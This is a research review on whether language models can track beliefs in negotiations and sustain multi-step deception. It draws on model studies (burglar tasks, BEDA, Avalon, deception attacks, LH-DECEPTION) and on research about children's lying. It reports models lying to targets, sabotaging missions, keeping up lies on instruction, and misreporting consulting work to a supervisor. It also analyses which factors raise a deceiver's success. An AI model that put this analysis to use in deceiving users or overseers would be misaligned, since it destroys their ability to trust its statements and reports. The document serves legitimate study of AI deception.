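*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether language models could follow a negotiation rather than take part in one. It used 395 conversations in which two people, playing campsite neighbours, divided up food, water and firewood. After each round, the models had to rank the items by how much each person wanted them, and by how much each person thought the other wanted them. They also had to identify the intention behind each remark.

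With a chain of thought, GPT-4 got 63 percent of the preference questions and 58 percent of the belief questions right, while three graduate students got 91 percent of both. GPT-4 tracked the speakers' beliefs correctly throughout the conversation in 14 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for the students.

The belief questions are second order, but the extra layer may add little. In Chan and colleagues' sample conversation, each person's belief always matches what the other has said they want, so a model could answer correctly by ignoring whose belief the question asks about and reporting what the other person said. The models also didn't negotiate themselves, so the test can't show whether understanding a negotiation helps a model bargain.

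### Telling a model what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence because it changed what a model knew while keeping the model the same. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, negotiated the sale of a car. They had to agree on ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

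The researchers scored each deal from 0 (no better for the agent than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal outcome). The table shows average scores for completed deals. It also shows averages that count failed negotiations as 0, which are calculated from those scores.

| Who received the list | Buyer | Seller | No deal | Buyer, failures included | Seller, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
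| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

There is no sign that the information gave its holder an advantage. Buyers hardly benefited from being informed, and informing the seller seems to have helped the buyer instead. The seller's loss on completed deals is small enough to be due to chance. The buyer's gain is too large for that, but it disappears once failed negotiations are counted. The failure rates are uncertain too, since the same uninformed setup failed 13 percent of the time in one experiment and 5 percent in another.

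It did help the two sides cooperate. When both had the list, their deals came closer to the point where neither could gain without the other losing (an average distance of 0.053, compared with 0.084).

The informed buyers evidently read the list, since by the middle of the negotiation their reasoning was right about the seller's priorities more than 70 percent of the time. Their difficulty was in acting on those beliefs, as in the simpler games with a belief-action gap.

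#### Accommodating sellers and opening prices

The sellers were too accommodating. When the two sides wanted different options for features such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price. Telling such a seller the buyer's preferences mainly gives it more concessions to make. The buyer's high scores may therefore be due more to the seller's readiness to concede than to the buyer's reasoning.

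Cosentino and colleagues also found that when agents moved towards what they thought the other side wanted, they usually gained nothing on their own priorities in the same offer. This measure does not count concessions that the other side made in return in its next offer, so the final deals are better evidence that sellers gave too much away.

In 123 deals for sedans, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. This looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay near the first number mentioned, although the researchers did not assign opening prices at random. If it is anchoring, an agent could get a better price by making an ambitious first offer, without modelling its opponent.

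Making the agents plan each exchange did not help. Before every offer in a second experiment, they had to name something to concede and something to demand in return. Among informed agents, failures rose from 13 to 20 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, and the deals were no more efficient.

### Do better estimates lead to better deals?

A model can estimate the other side's preferences fairly accurately without improving the outcome. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026), six copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated over a sports facility. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six parties. The researchers varied how the parties estimated each other's preferences and ran 500 negotiations for each method.

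| How parties estimated preferences | Leader's average error | All six agreed, only leader estimating | All six agreed, everyone estimating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 guessed the scores | 163 | 40% | 32% |
| Statistical model of past offers | 189 | 45% | 56% |
| Statistical model of offers and statements | 159 | 46% | 62% |

The parties reached full agreement 37 percent of the time without explicit estimates. They did so less often when everyone used GPT-4.1's own estimates, even though these were almost as accurate as the best method's.

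Konishi and colleagues suggest that their combined method worked best because it was about equally accurate for every party. But the accuracy of the method based only on offers varied most between parties, with errors from 112 to 324, and it still led to more agreements than GPT-4.1's guesses. The researchers reported only the leader's errors, so a simpler possibility is that the other five parties guessed badly. The results measure whether the group agreed, so they don't show whether a party with a good estimate gets a larger share.

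*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared belief accuracy with the quality of deals more directly. Models from two families conducted 160 negotiations over job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues, and both sides wanted the same outcome on one of them. The models reached a deal 96 percent of the time but missed the best outcome on the shared issue in 77 percent of deals. A random choice among the deals acceptable to both sides would have missed it about 75 percent of the time.

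The researchers then had a model read each transcript as if it were one of the negotiators and name the partner's top priority. It was right 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In the half of negotiations with more accurate answers, the parties lost 20.0 percent of the possible joint value, compared with 21.3 percent in the other half. They also got the best outcome on the shared issue more often, in 26.7 percent of deals compared with 18.8 percent, but that difference of about six deals could easily be chance. Because one model answered all the questions for both families, its answers may not reflect what the negotiators themselves believed.

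The model scored higher on a second-order question, which asked what the partner thought the negotiator's own top priority was. Its answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5 percent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that agents follow the conversation better than they infer hidden preferences. But the same model also supplied the partner's reported belief after reading the same transcript, which may explain some of the agreement.

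The model's estimates also depended on its own priorities. Li and colleagues had it read the transcripts as an outsider with priorities of its own. It identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6 percent of the time when its priorities matched that negotiator's, but 51.6 percent when they were reversed. The conversation was identical in both cases, so a model can seem to understand a partner better just because their priorities match.

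## What does a deception of several steps require?

A bluff in Strategic Claim lasts one round. A lie told in conversation has to survive follow-up questions, and sometimes a meeting between two people who heard it separately. Keeping up a deception like this makes three demands on the deceiver:

- Belief depth: working out what the target will believe and, if the target is suspicious, what the target thinks the deceiver intends.
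- Planning: choosing early statements for their effect on later ones.
- Consistency: remembering who has heard what, and keeping new statements compatible with it.

In *Children as Liars and Targets of Lies*, Knapp, McGlone and colleagues similarly distinguish between perspective-taking, planning and working memory, which is the ability to hold and update several pieces of information at once.

### How deep does a lie have to go?

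*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) defines lying as saying something one believes to be false with the intention that someone else will believe it. If the listener is trusting, the liar needs only a first-order belief. For example, Amy tells Ben that the cake is in the cupboard because she expects that he will then think it is there.

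If Ben is suspicious, he thinks Amy wants the cake for herself. Amy has to allow for this second-order belief, perhaps by convincing him that she doesn't like cake. A double bluff adds another layer. Amy truthfully says the cake is in the fridge, expecting Ben to think she wants him to believe it is there, and therefore to look elsewhere.

Deception also depends on how deeply the listener can reason. Top and colleagues model agents who can switch perspectives only a limited number of times, and give examples of lies that a listener cannot understand because of this limit. A deceiver gains little from a subtle lie that the target cannot follow.

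They also describe credulous listeners, who believe any lie, and sceptical ones, who reject a lie that conflicts with what they already believe. To fool a sceptical listener, Amy needs to know what the listener already believes, including anything she said earlier. Even a first-order lie may therefore have to be consistent with those beliefs.

Planning can't be completely separated from belief either. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, repeat Wimmer and Perner's point that a deceiver has to treat the other person's false belief as a sub-goal in a plan.

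### One lie, two listeners

Suppose a dealer hides a coin in one of three boxes, red, blue and green, and Amy sees it go into the green one. A secret card has made her a thief, who wins if nobody finds the coin. The other possible role is a guide, who wins if somebody does. Ben and Carol know that Amy saw where the coin went, but they don't know her role. They are rivals, and each will open one box at the end. Carol has already peeked into the red box and found it empty. Amy noticed this, but Ben did not.

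| Turn | What happens | Deepest belief Amy has to consider | What else the turn requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben asks Amy in private where the coin is. She says blue. | Ben will think it is in the blue box (first order) | Planning: "red" would also fool Ben, but Carol could tell him it is empty |
| 2 | Ben asks whether the dealer took the coin near another box. She says no. | Ben will think the dealer went straight to blue (first order) | Consistency: only Ben has heard this claim |
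| 3 | Ben asks her not to tell Carol. She won't promise. | Ben will know she told Carol if the two of them talk (first order) | Planning: she may want Carol to check the story with Ben |
| 4 | Carol asks in private where the coin is. Amy says blue. | Carol will think it is in the blue box (first order) | Consistency: the answer has to match Ben's |
| 5 | Carol says that a thief would say that too. Amy replies, "Ask Ben. I told him the same." | Carol thinks Amy may want the coin to stay hidden (second order) | Consistency: Amy has to remember what she told Ben |
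| 6 | All three meet. Carol says she saw the dealer open the green box. Amy says that was before the dealer had the coin. | Both will think the green box is empty (first order) | Consistency: the answer has to fit what each of them has heard |

Five of the six turns require only first-order beliefs. Meanwhile, the record grows from zero to seven statements, four to Ben and three to Carol, counting a statement once for each person who hears it.

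Turn 6 is difficult because the two listeners have heard different things. Amy could say that the dealer tried the green box first and then changed to blue, which would satisfy Carol but contradict what Ben heard at turn 2. Amy could make this mistake by forgetting her earlier answer, even if she understood both listeners perfectly.

Belief depth can matter even when many turns are shallow. If Carol stays suspicious at turn 5, she will conclude that the coin isn't in the blue box. She knows that the red one is empty, so she will open the green one. Amy could therefore lose the game through one failure of second-order reasoning, however well she remembers her statements. In a game where every listener was suspicious from the start, most turns would require second-order reasoning, as turn 5 does.

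If Amy had foreseen Carol's suspicion, she could have tried a double bluff at turn 4 by truthfully saying "green", hoping Carol would open the blue box. But Ben had already heard "blue", so he and Carol would have noticed the contradiction as soon as they compared what they had heard.

### How small errors add up

A long deception may include only a few difficult belief inferences but a large number of statements, each of which could go wrong. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the effect. Suppose a deception requires one difficult inference, which the deceiver gets right 80 percent of the time, and twenty statements, each with a 95 percent chance of staying consistent. If these chances are independent and any error ends the deception, the probability of success is

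0.80 × 0.95^20 ≈ 0.80 × 0.36 ≈ 0.29.

| Change | Belief inference correct | Each statement consistent | Number of statements | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 95% | 20 | 0.29 |
| Perfect belief inference | 100% | 95% | 20 | 0.36 |
| Better consistency | 80% | 99% | 20 | 0.65 |
| A plan that needs fewer statements | 80% | 95% | 10 | 0.48 |

Perfect belief reasoning helps only a little here, but raising consistency from 95 to 99 percent more than doubles the chance of success. Planning can also help by reducing the number of statements the deceiver has to keep consistent.

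The result holds only if the deception requires just one difficult inference. If it required five, each correct 80 percent of the time, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.33, so belief errors would lower the chance of success about as much as the twenty statements do.

The estimate of 0.29 also assumes that errors in different statements are independent, which may not be true. A deceiver who confuses Ben with Carol may make the same mistake in several statements. In the extreme case, all the inconsistent statements would occur in the same 5 percent of games. Each statement would still be consistent 95 percent of the time on average, but the deceiver would get through 95 percent of games without a contradiction, and the overall chance of success would be 0.76.

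The chance of a contradiction could also rise during the game, because each new statement has to fit all the earlier ones. Twenty statements form 190 pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.5 percent chance of clashing, the chance of no clash would be 0.39, close to the figure above. But forty statements form 780 pairs, and the chance would fall to 0.02, compared with 0.13 if each statement had a 95 percent chance of being consistent. A contradiction doesn't always end a deception, though, since listeners may miss it or accept an excuse.

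### Children who lie and then give themselves away

Research on children suggests that the demands are linked. Much of it concerns semantic leakage, in which a liar reveals something that a truthful speaker could not have known. In *It takes one to know one*, Yeter, Kooi and colleagues describe a mother who finds a half-eaten apple in her bed and asks her two sons who put something there. Peter says he didn't put anything in her bed, while Tom says he didn't put an apple there, although she never mentioned one.

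Children learn to lie years before they can reliably maintain a lie. According to the developmental model that Yeter and colleagues describe, some children deny wrongdoing from about age two. At three or four, they also try to look honest, but most still give themselves away when someone questions them further. Between six and eight, they get better at maintaining the lie.

Yeter and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Talwar, Gordon and Lee, who found that the ability to maintain a lie over several questions was related to second-order belief understanding. Suppose a child has secretly looked at an answer and denied looking, and the researcher then asks the child to guess the answer. To feign ignorance convincingly, the child has to realise that the researcher thinks the child doesn't know the answer.

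The broader evidence shows a consistent but modest link between lying and understanding beliefs. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, combined 81 studies of 7,826 children and found an average correlation of 0.23 between the two abilities, so they share about 5 percent of their variation. The link was strongest for maintaining lies. Lying was more closely related to first-order than to second-order understanding, but that comparison covers all kinds of lying, so second-order beliefs could still matter more when children have to maintain a lie.

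Memory seems to matter too. In *Liar, Liar, Working Memory on Fire*, Alloway, McCallum and colleagues (2015) gave six- and seven-year-olds a trivia game that ended with a question about an invented cartoon character. The researcher told the children not to look at the answer on the back of the card, then left the room. Of 114 children, 28 looked, and all but one of these denied it.

Nearly all the children who looked gave the character's correct name, although a guess would be right only one time in four. They may have understood the risk and wanted the prize anyway. The researcher then asked them to guess the colour of the ink and the picture on the back. Children who hid their knowledge on both questions had better verbal working memory than those who revealed it on at least one.

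This evidence is weak because the comparison included only 26 children who had looked and lied, and the key result was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Alloway and colleagues did not test the same children's understanding of beliefs, so the study can't show which ability mattered more.

They also report a similar result for older children from Evans and Lee (2011), in *Verbal Deception From Late Childhood to Middle Adolescence*. The 8- to 16-year-olds who could repeat longer lists of digits backwards were better at concealing their lies. Evans and Lee also measured planning, which is harder to test. *The emerging ability to maintain lies in pre-school aged children* points out that the puzzle scores in another study of young children's lies do not directly measure planning.

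Telling a simple lie may require much less than maintaining one. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (2021), Zhao, Shang and colleagues had 97 Chinese children, nearly four years old on average, hide a sticker in one of two cups and tell an experimenter where it was. The experimenter always looked where the child said. At the first test, the children misled the experimenter in an average of 4.55 out of ten trials, although only 10 percent answered a false-belief question correctly. Neither false-belief understanding nor working memory predicted how their lying developed over the next eight months.

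The children could win by repeating the same trick, and nobody asked them follow-up questions. Some may have learned that naming the wrong cup wins a sticker, without thinking about what the experimenter believed.

Lying can also be related to working memory without being related to theory of mind, as Ma, Sai and colleagues (2019) found in *Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder's Lying is Correlated with Their Working Memory*.

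An experiment with adults gives more direct evidence that keeping a story consistent is hard in itself. *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection* (Vrij, Mann and colleagues, 2007) had 80 mock suspects lie or tell the truth about a staged event. Some had to tell their story in reverse order, and their interviews contained many more signs of deceit. Reversing the order makes a false account harder to keep consistent without requiring deeper beliefs about the interviewer. But it also disrupts a story that the liar planned in the normal order, so the effect may not be due to memory alone.

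### Supplying one thing at a time

Instead of making one demand harder, an experimenter could remove it and see whether the deception then succeeds. In the game with the coin, the player in Amy's position could receive one of three kinds of help:

- Correct beliefs: before each turn, the experimenter tells the player what Ben and Carol currently believe, including that Carol is suspicious.
- A plan: before the first turn, the experimenter advises the player to tell both of them "blue" and to leave Carol free to check with Ben.
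- A record: the player can consult an up-to-date list of what each listener has heard.

If only the record raised the success rate, this would suggest that the player had been failing mainly at consistency.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes how researchers used a hide-and-seek game to find children who didn't yet lie. Gao, Chen and Huang (2024) report that training in theory of mind then caused previously honest children to start lying in the game. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it shows only that understanding others' beliefs can help children begin to lie, not that it helps them maintain a lie.

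The results of such a test can depend on which kind of help comes first. In the invented example with twenty statements, supplying perfect beliefs alone raises the chance of success from 0.29 to 0.36, a gain of 7 percentage points. If the player already has a record that prevents every contradiction, perfect beliefs raise the chance from 0.80 to 1, a gain of 20 points. An experimenter who tried each kind of help only on its own could wrongly conclude that belief reasoning hardly matters, because failures of consistency hid its benefit.

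The three kinds of help also overlap. A list of what Carol has heard shows much of what she believes, at least while she trusts Amy. Advice to tell Ben and Carol the same story implies that they may compare what they heard. Alloway and colleagues suggest that a child holds both the facts and the researcher's perspective in working memory. Telling the child what the researcher thinks might therefore free memory for keeping the story consistent, and a failure of memory would then look like a failure of belief reasoning.

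If giving a player correct beliefs doesn't improve its play, the player may not have used them. Llama 3 70B still lost points in rock-paper-scissors after Riemer and colleagues told it the opponent's next move. If correct beliefs do improve play, it may be because any extra text before each turn leads to more careful play. An experimenter could check this by giving some players irrelevant notes of the same length.

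A full version of the test would therefore have eight conditions: no help, each of the three kinds of help alone, each pair, and all three together. If players still failed with all three, they would probably be having trouble using the information rather than obtaining it.

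## Which fails first in multi-step deception: belief depth, planning or consistency?

No experiment appears to have settled which fails first, because none has varied belief depth, planning and consistency for the same model. The evidence so far suggests that belief depth is often not the first to fail. Some models had trouble in tasks that required only first-order beliefs, either because they didn't find out what the other side knew or because they dropped or contradicted an earlier lie. Most of these models date from 2023 to 2025, though, and stronger ones may fail in a different order.

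### Lying to someone who expects a trick

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) tests ten models on short scenarios about a house with an expensive item in one room and a cheap one in another. In the belief tasks, the scenario states which room "you" pointed out to a visitor, and the model predicts where the visitor will look. In the deception tasks, a burglar asks where the expensive item is, and the model chooses which room to point to. Parallel tasks use a label on a box instead of pointing.

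In the second-order tasks, the target expects a trick. Someone has warned the visitor, or a friend reports that the burglar knows about the plan to mislead him. To mislead this burglar, the model has to double-bluff by pointing to the room where the expensive item really is.

The table shows the percentage of right answers. Each task had two options, so guessing would yield about 50 percent.

| Task | GPT-4, pointing | GPT-4, label | ChatGPT, pointing | ChatGPT, label |
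|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order belief | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| Second-order belief | 95.4 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
| First-order deception | 98.3 | 100 | 89.6 | 97.9 |
| Second-order deception | 11.7 | 62.1 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Second-order deception, chain of thought | 70.0 | 72.9 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

Both models lied almost perfectly to a trusting burglar. When the burglar expected a trick, ChatGPT's scores fell far below chance, as did GPT-4's score on the pointing task. The models seem to have answered as if the burglar were still trusting, which looks like a failure of belief depth.

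But the second-order belief questions require the same belief about the target, and GPT-4 got at least 95 percent of them right, so it could work out what a forewarned person would do. It had difficulty instead with comparing the results of two possible actions and choosing between them, which resembles the belief-action gap in simpler games. The pointing and label tasks have the same depth, yet GPT-4's scores on them differed by 50 points. Hagendorff also noticed that models often lost track of which item was in which place while working through the extra layer.

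A chain of thought raised GPT-4's score on the pointing task from 12 to 70 percent at the same task depth, so depth was not a fixed limit for this model. The size of the gain is hard to interpret, because the right answer in the second-order tasks is also the honest one. A model that always told the truth would get all the second-order tasks right and all the first-order deception tasks wrong. Hagendorff reports chain-of-thought scores only for the second-order tasks, so a shift towards honesty could explain part of the gain.

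Across the ten models, first-order belief scores correlated with first-order deception scores at 0.61 for pointing and 0.67 for labels. With so few models, only the correlation for labels is statistically significant. General ability could explain both correlations, because the models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

#### Later versions of the burglar task

Nobody seems to have repeated the second-order tasks on current models. Keller and Eisenmann's 2026 overview still cites the first-order result as evidence that models can deceive, and adds that the improvement over older models could be due to size, memorised text or newer training methods. *BeHonest* (2024) reuses the burglar scenario with 200 prompts, but it measures how readily models lie, not how well they handle a suspicious target.

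*BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a more useful follow-up, turns the scenario into a conversation and changes what the deceiver knows. The researchers trained a small separate model to estimate which facts about the surroundings the burglar already knew. Their program used these estimates to select a fact for the main model to mention. They left the main model unchanged and compared results with no estimates, random estimates and the trained model's estimates.

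Across the seven main models, the burglar chose the wrong container in an average of 57 percent of conversations without estimates, 59 percent with random estimates and 68 percent with the trained model's estimates. Every main model did best with the trained model's estimates. Random estimates made little difference, so the benefit evidently came from the content of the estimates and not just from the extra text.

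This comes close to one part of the restoration test, in which an experimenter supplies one kind of help at a time. It shows that better information about a listener can improve deception. But the beliefs were only first order, and the program also chose what to mention, which is partly planning. Li and colleagues did not supply a plan alone or a record alone, so the three kinds of help can't be compared.

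Chain of thought helped much less reliably than it had with GPT-4. It raised success by 15.5 points for one version of Qwen 2.5 and lowered it by 16.3 points for a larger one. On average, the seven models did slightly worse with it.

### Finding out what the other side knows

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from depth more cleanly, using a persuasion game called MindGames (not the competition of the same name). The persuader has to change someone's choice by revealing the right facts and withholding others.

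The target chooses among three proposals, each of which affects three things the target may care about. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the target knows five. At first, the target prefers one of the two proposals the persuader doesn't want. If it knew all nine effects, it would prefer the other. It chooses the persuader's proposal only if it learns a particular two of the four effects it doesn't know and does not learn the remaining two.

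The persuader may leave things out but can't say anything false, so the task tests selective disclosure rather than lying. The persuader also doesn't have to work to stay consistent, since true statements can't contradict each other.

In the first experiments, the target was a program that treated every message as true. It revealed its information and preferences only when asked. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader saw these from the start and could win with a single message. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader had to ask for them.

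Someone who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The second is the chance that both helpful facts come up among the seven that remain. Their product peaks at 7.5 percent with six facts.

In a second paper, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and then replaced the program with human targets. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

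| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o1-preview | Not significantly above 10% | 78% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

(The exact figure for o1-preview is unclear. One comparison in the first paper implies 10 percent, and another implies 18. Both papers use the same 124 human persuaders for the program, so the first row is a single result.)

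#### What the program shows about planning

Both models did far better when they could see what the program knew and wanted, but people did not. The persuader needs the same first-order beliefs about the target in either condition, so a limit on depth can't explain the models' results. In the hidden condition, the persuader also has to realise what information is missing, ask for it and wait for the answer before revealing anything.

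In the hidden condition, o3 asked 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for people, but it also revealed 5.3 facts, while people revealed 2.5. Its success rate of 6 percent was close to the 7.4 percent expected from revealing five facts at random. The earlier model, o1-preview, revealed 2.3 facts in its first message alone.

Moore and colleagues also tested several changes to the hidden condition in the 2025 study, with 20 games each. Showing o1-preview an example of a winning game raised its success rate to 60 percent. When the model had to choose explicitly between asking and revealing on each turn, it won 80 percent of games, about the same as when it could see the target's knowledge and values. A hint that it might want to ask about preferences did not help.

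The explicit choice supplied only part of a plan, and the revealed condition supplied only beliefs. Usually, o1-preview didn't try to learn about a target, though it could use what it learned. Either condition was enough for the model, probably because both made up for that missing step. But the explicit choice also replaced free conversation with a fixed format, so some of the gain may have come from clearer questions.

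DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the explicit choice. Models without reasoning asked more questions after the changes but did not win more often, so asking was not their only difficulty.

These experiments are the best evidence that planning can fail while depth is adequate, because they hold the required depth constant and rule out contradictions. A persuader in the hidden condition also has to remember the answers, so the experiments don't isolate planning completely. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that limits on working memory or knowledge tracking, or the program's unhelpful way of talking, could contribute to the failures. The experiments also didn't test a suspicious target, so they don't show whether planning would still fail first against one.

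#### Why human targets are easier

With human targets, o3 persuaded at least as often as people did, even when it couldn't see what the target knew. Yet it asked fewer questions than before, about one every two games. The same conversations would rarely have worked on the program, so o3 had not become a better planner. The researchers gave the program the facts that o3 had revealed to people with assigned values. In the hidden games, the program chose o3's proposal 2 percent of the time, while the human targets chose it 51 percent of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 2 and 34 percent.

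Unlike the program, the human targets often volunteered what they knew or wanted, so the persuader didn't have to ask. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, while people could go along with the persuader. People with their own values could also change their minds about what mattered. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which challenged the target's priorities but didn't fill a gap in their knowledge.

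The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers discarded about half of the games, where the target's first choice did not match the target's values, and o3's 94 percent is based on 18 games. But the comparison with the program still shows that a model can often change people's minds without finding out what they know. Success with human targets is therefore a poor measure of planning, and probably would be in deception games too.

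### When does a model settle on deceiving?

A plan to deceive should exist before the first false statement. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) searched the reasoning of four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters for the moment when each decided whether to deceive. The models faced five situations in which they could gain by misleading someone, including a card game, a used car sale and a job offer negotiation. The prompts never told them to deceive.

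The researchers cut each chain of thought after a given sentence, let the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. If *p*(*k*) is the share after sentence *k*, the effect of that sentence is

Δ(*k*) = *p*(*k*) − *p*(*k*−1).

They counted a rise of more than 0.3 in the share of deceptive continuations as an abrupt commitment to deceive, and a fall of more than 0.3 as an abrupt commitment to honesty. For example, if 10 of the 50 continuations were deceptive before a sentence and 30 were after it, the share would rise by 0.4.

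| Model | Deceptive cases with an abrupt commitment | Average position in the reasoning | Honest cases with an abrupt commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 58.2% | 66.5% of the way through | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% |

When the model abruptly committed to deceiving, it did so on average more than halfway through its reasoning, so it apparently had not started with a settled intention and then worked out how to carry it out. A majority of human readers predicted deception in 26 percent of cases when the excerpt stopped just before the critical sentence, and in 79 percent when the excerpt included it.

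Three of the four models showed no abrupt commitment in most of their deceptive cases. Their intention to deceive may have built up gradually, or it may have been there from the beginning. The last column is weak evidence for the second explanation in gpt-oss-20b. If that model already leaned towards deception when it started to reason, its intention to deceive could rise only a little in deceptive cases and would have to fall sharply in honest ones.

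The selection of cases also makes early decisions harder to find. Merrill and Srivastava kept only situations in which the same model sometimes deceived and sometimes didn't, which excludes any where it would always deceive. Some labels are doubtful too. In a maze game, for example, they labeled every recommendation that was not on a shortest route as deceptive, although some may have been mistakes.

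Each chain of thought led to a single decision, so a model that commits late within one may still be able to plan a deception over several turns. The study measured when models chose to deceive, not how well they did it, and it didn't vary belief depth, planning or consistency.

### Cooperating now to deceive later

Avalon, a game of hidden roles, can show how models plan over a longer period. In the five-player version, three good players try to complete missions that two evil players can secretly sabotage. The players vote on who goes on each mission, so an evil player may gain from letting an early mission succeed and using the resulting trust later.

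In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), copies of GPT-5.1 played 188 games. Evil players let early missions pass in 9 of 12 five-player games at medium or high reasoning effort. At low effort, they did so in none of the 6 matching games and in 27 of 76 others. The model and rules were the same, so extra reasoning probably made this behaviour more common, although the samples are small and many of the games shared memories.

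Holding back on the first mission may not have required much planning. That mission has only two members, and if it fails, everyone will suspect both of them, so an evil player could hold back just to avoid immediate suspicion. More reasoning could improve belief depth and consistency as well as planning, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered. Ellawela reports how often evil players held back, but not whether those who did won more games.

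#### What memory changes

In some series of games, the players learned everyone's role after each game and wrote down what they had observed about each other. They could read these notes in later games. In one series of 50 games, the two players described most favourably after 20 games went on to take part in 46 percent more missions than the two described least favourably.

This reputation could help a deceiver. The game assigned roles at random each time, so a player who had been good in earlier games was no less likely to be evil in the next. Some players recognised this. In game 35, one warned that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted player had drawn an evil role.

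Overall, though, evil players did no better with memory. Ellawela compared games with and without it at six table sizes, with ten games in each condition.

| Players | Evil wins with memory | Evil wins without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | 50% | 60% |
| 7 | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 100% | 90% |
| 9 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 80% | 100% |
| All | 67% | 80% |

The overall difference could be due to chance. Even a real difference wouldn't show that memory makes models worse at deceiving, because the good players also had notes and may have become better at detecting deception. In *Triadic Werewolf*, by contrast, only the Jester received lessons from earlier games.

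The notes covered only previous games, and players could read the current game's discussion whether or not they had notes. The experiment therefore tests the effect of reputation, but not whether a better record of what was said helps a deceiver stay consistent.

### Keeping to the same lie

*Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2025) measured consistency directly. The researchers instructed several models to deceive a user consistently and gave them 600 trivia, translation and arithmetic questions. When a model gave a false answer to a question it could normally answer correctly, they had it do an unrelated task and then asked a follow-up question. They checked whether the second answer was also false and, if so, whether it was consistent with the first.

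The models failed in different ways. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B usually obeyed the instruction at first, giving false answers to 80 to 99 percent of questions. But only 7 to 8 percent of their follow-up answers were deceptive, and 47 to 59 percent of those were consistent with the original lie. The reasoning model o1 did much better, deceiving again 91 percent of the time after an initial lie, and 75 percent of those answers were consistent with the first. GPT-4o lied less often at the start, but up to 88 percent of its repeated deceptions were consistent.

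Multiplying o1's two rates shows that about 69 percent of its lies survived one follow-up question. If each further question carried the same independent risk, about 22 percent would survive four questions. This projection is rough because the lies that survive the first question may be easier to maintain.

The user in this test had no particular reason to be suspicious, so the model needed at most a first-order belief about what the user would think. The failures are good evidence that a deception can fail even when it requires no difficult belief inference. They are weaker evidence of a memory problem, because the model could still read its first lie in the conversation and a separate record would have added little. Gemini and Llama may instead have stopped following the instruction and gone back to answering honestly.

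Some follow-up questions also tested more than consistency. In the arithmetic and translation tasks, the model had to work backwards from its own false answer, and a mistake in doing so would count as an inconsistency. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that models had trouble recalling the instruction while also building on what they had said earlier.

The results for o1 and o1-preview come closest to comparing planning and consistency within one family of models. In the persuasion game, o1-preview rarely succeeded when it had to find out what the target knew, while o1 usually kept a lie going through one follow-up question. These results don't establish that planning fails before consistency, because the tasks were not equally difficult and a single follow-up question is a mild test. Consistency might fail first if the model had to deceive several listeners who had heard different things.

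#### Deception over a long project

*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied much longer interactions. It had 11 models work through 14 linked consulting tasks for a startup. Another model acted as supervisor and could ask for up to two revisions of each task, so a run lasted 14 to 42 rounds. Unexpected events, such as investors threatening to withdraw their money, put the models under pressure to misreport their work. Afterwards, a third model read the whole record and flagged the rounds that contained deception.

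The share of flagged rounds ranged from 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 percent for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Models with longer runs deceived in a larger share of rounds, with a correlation of 0.72. All the models had the same 14 tasks, so the longer runs had more revisions.

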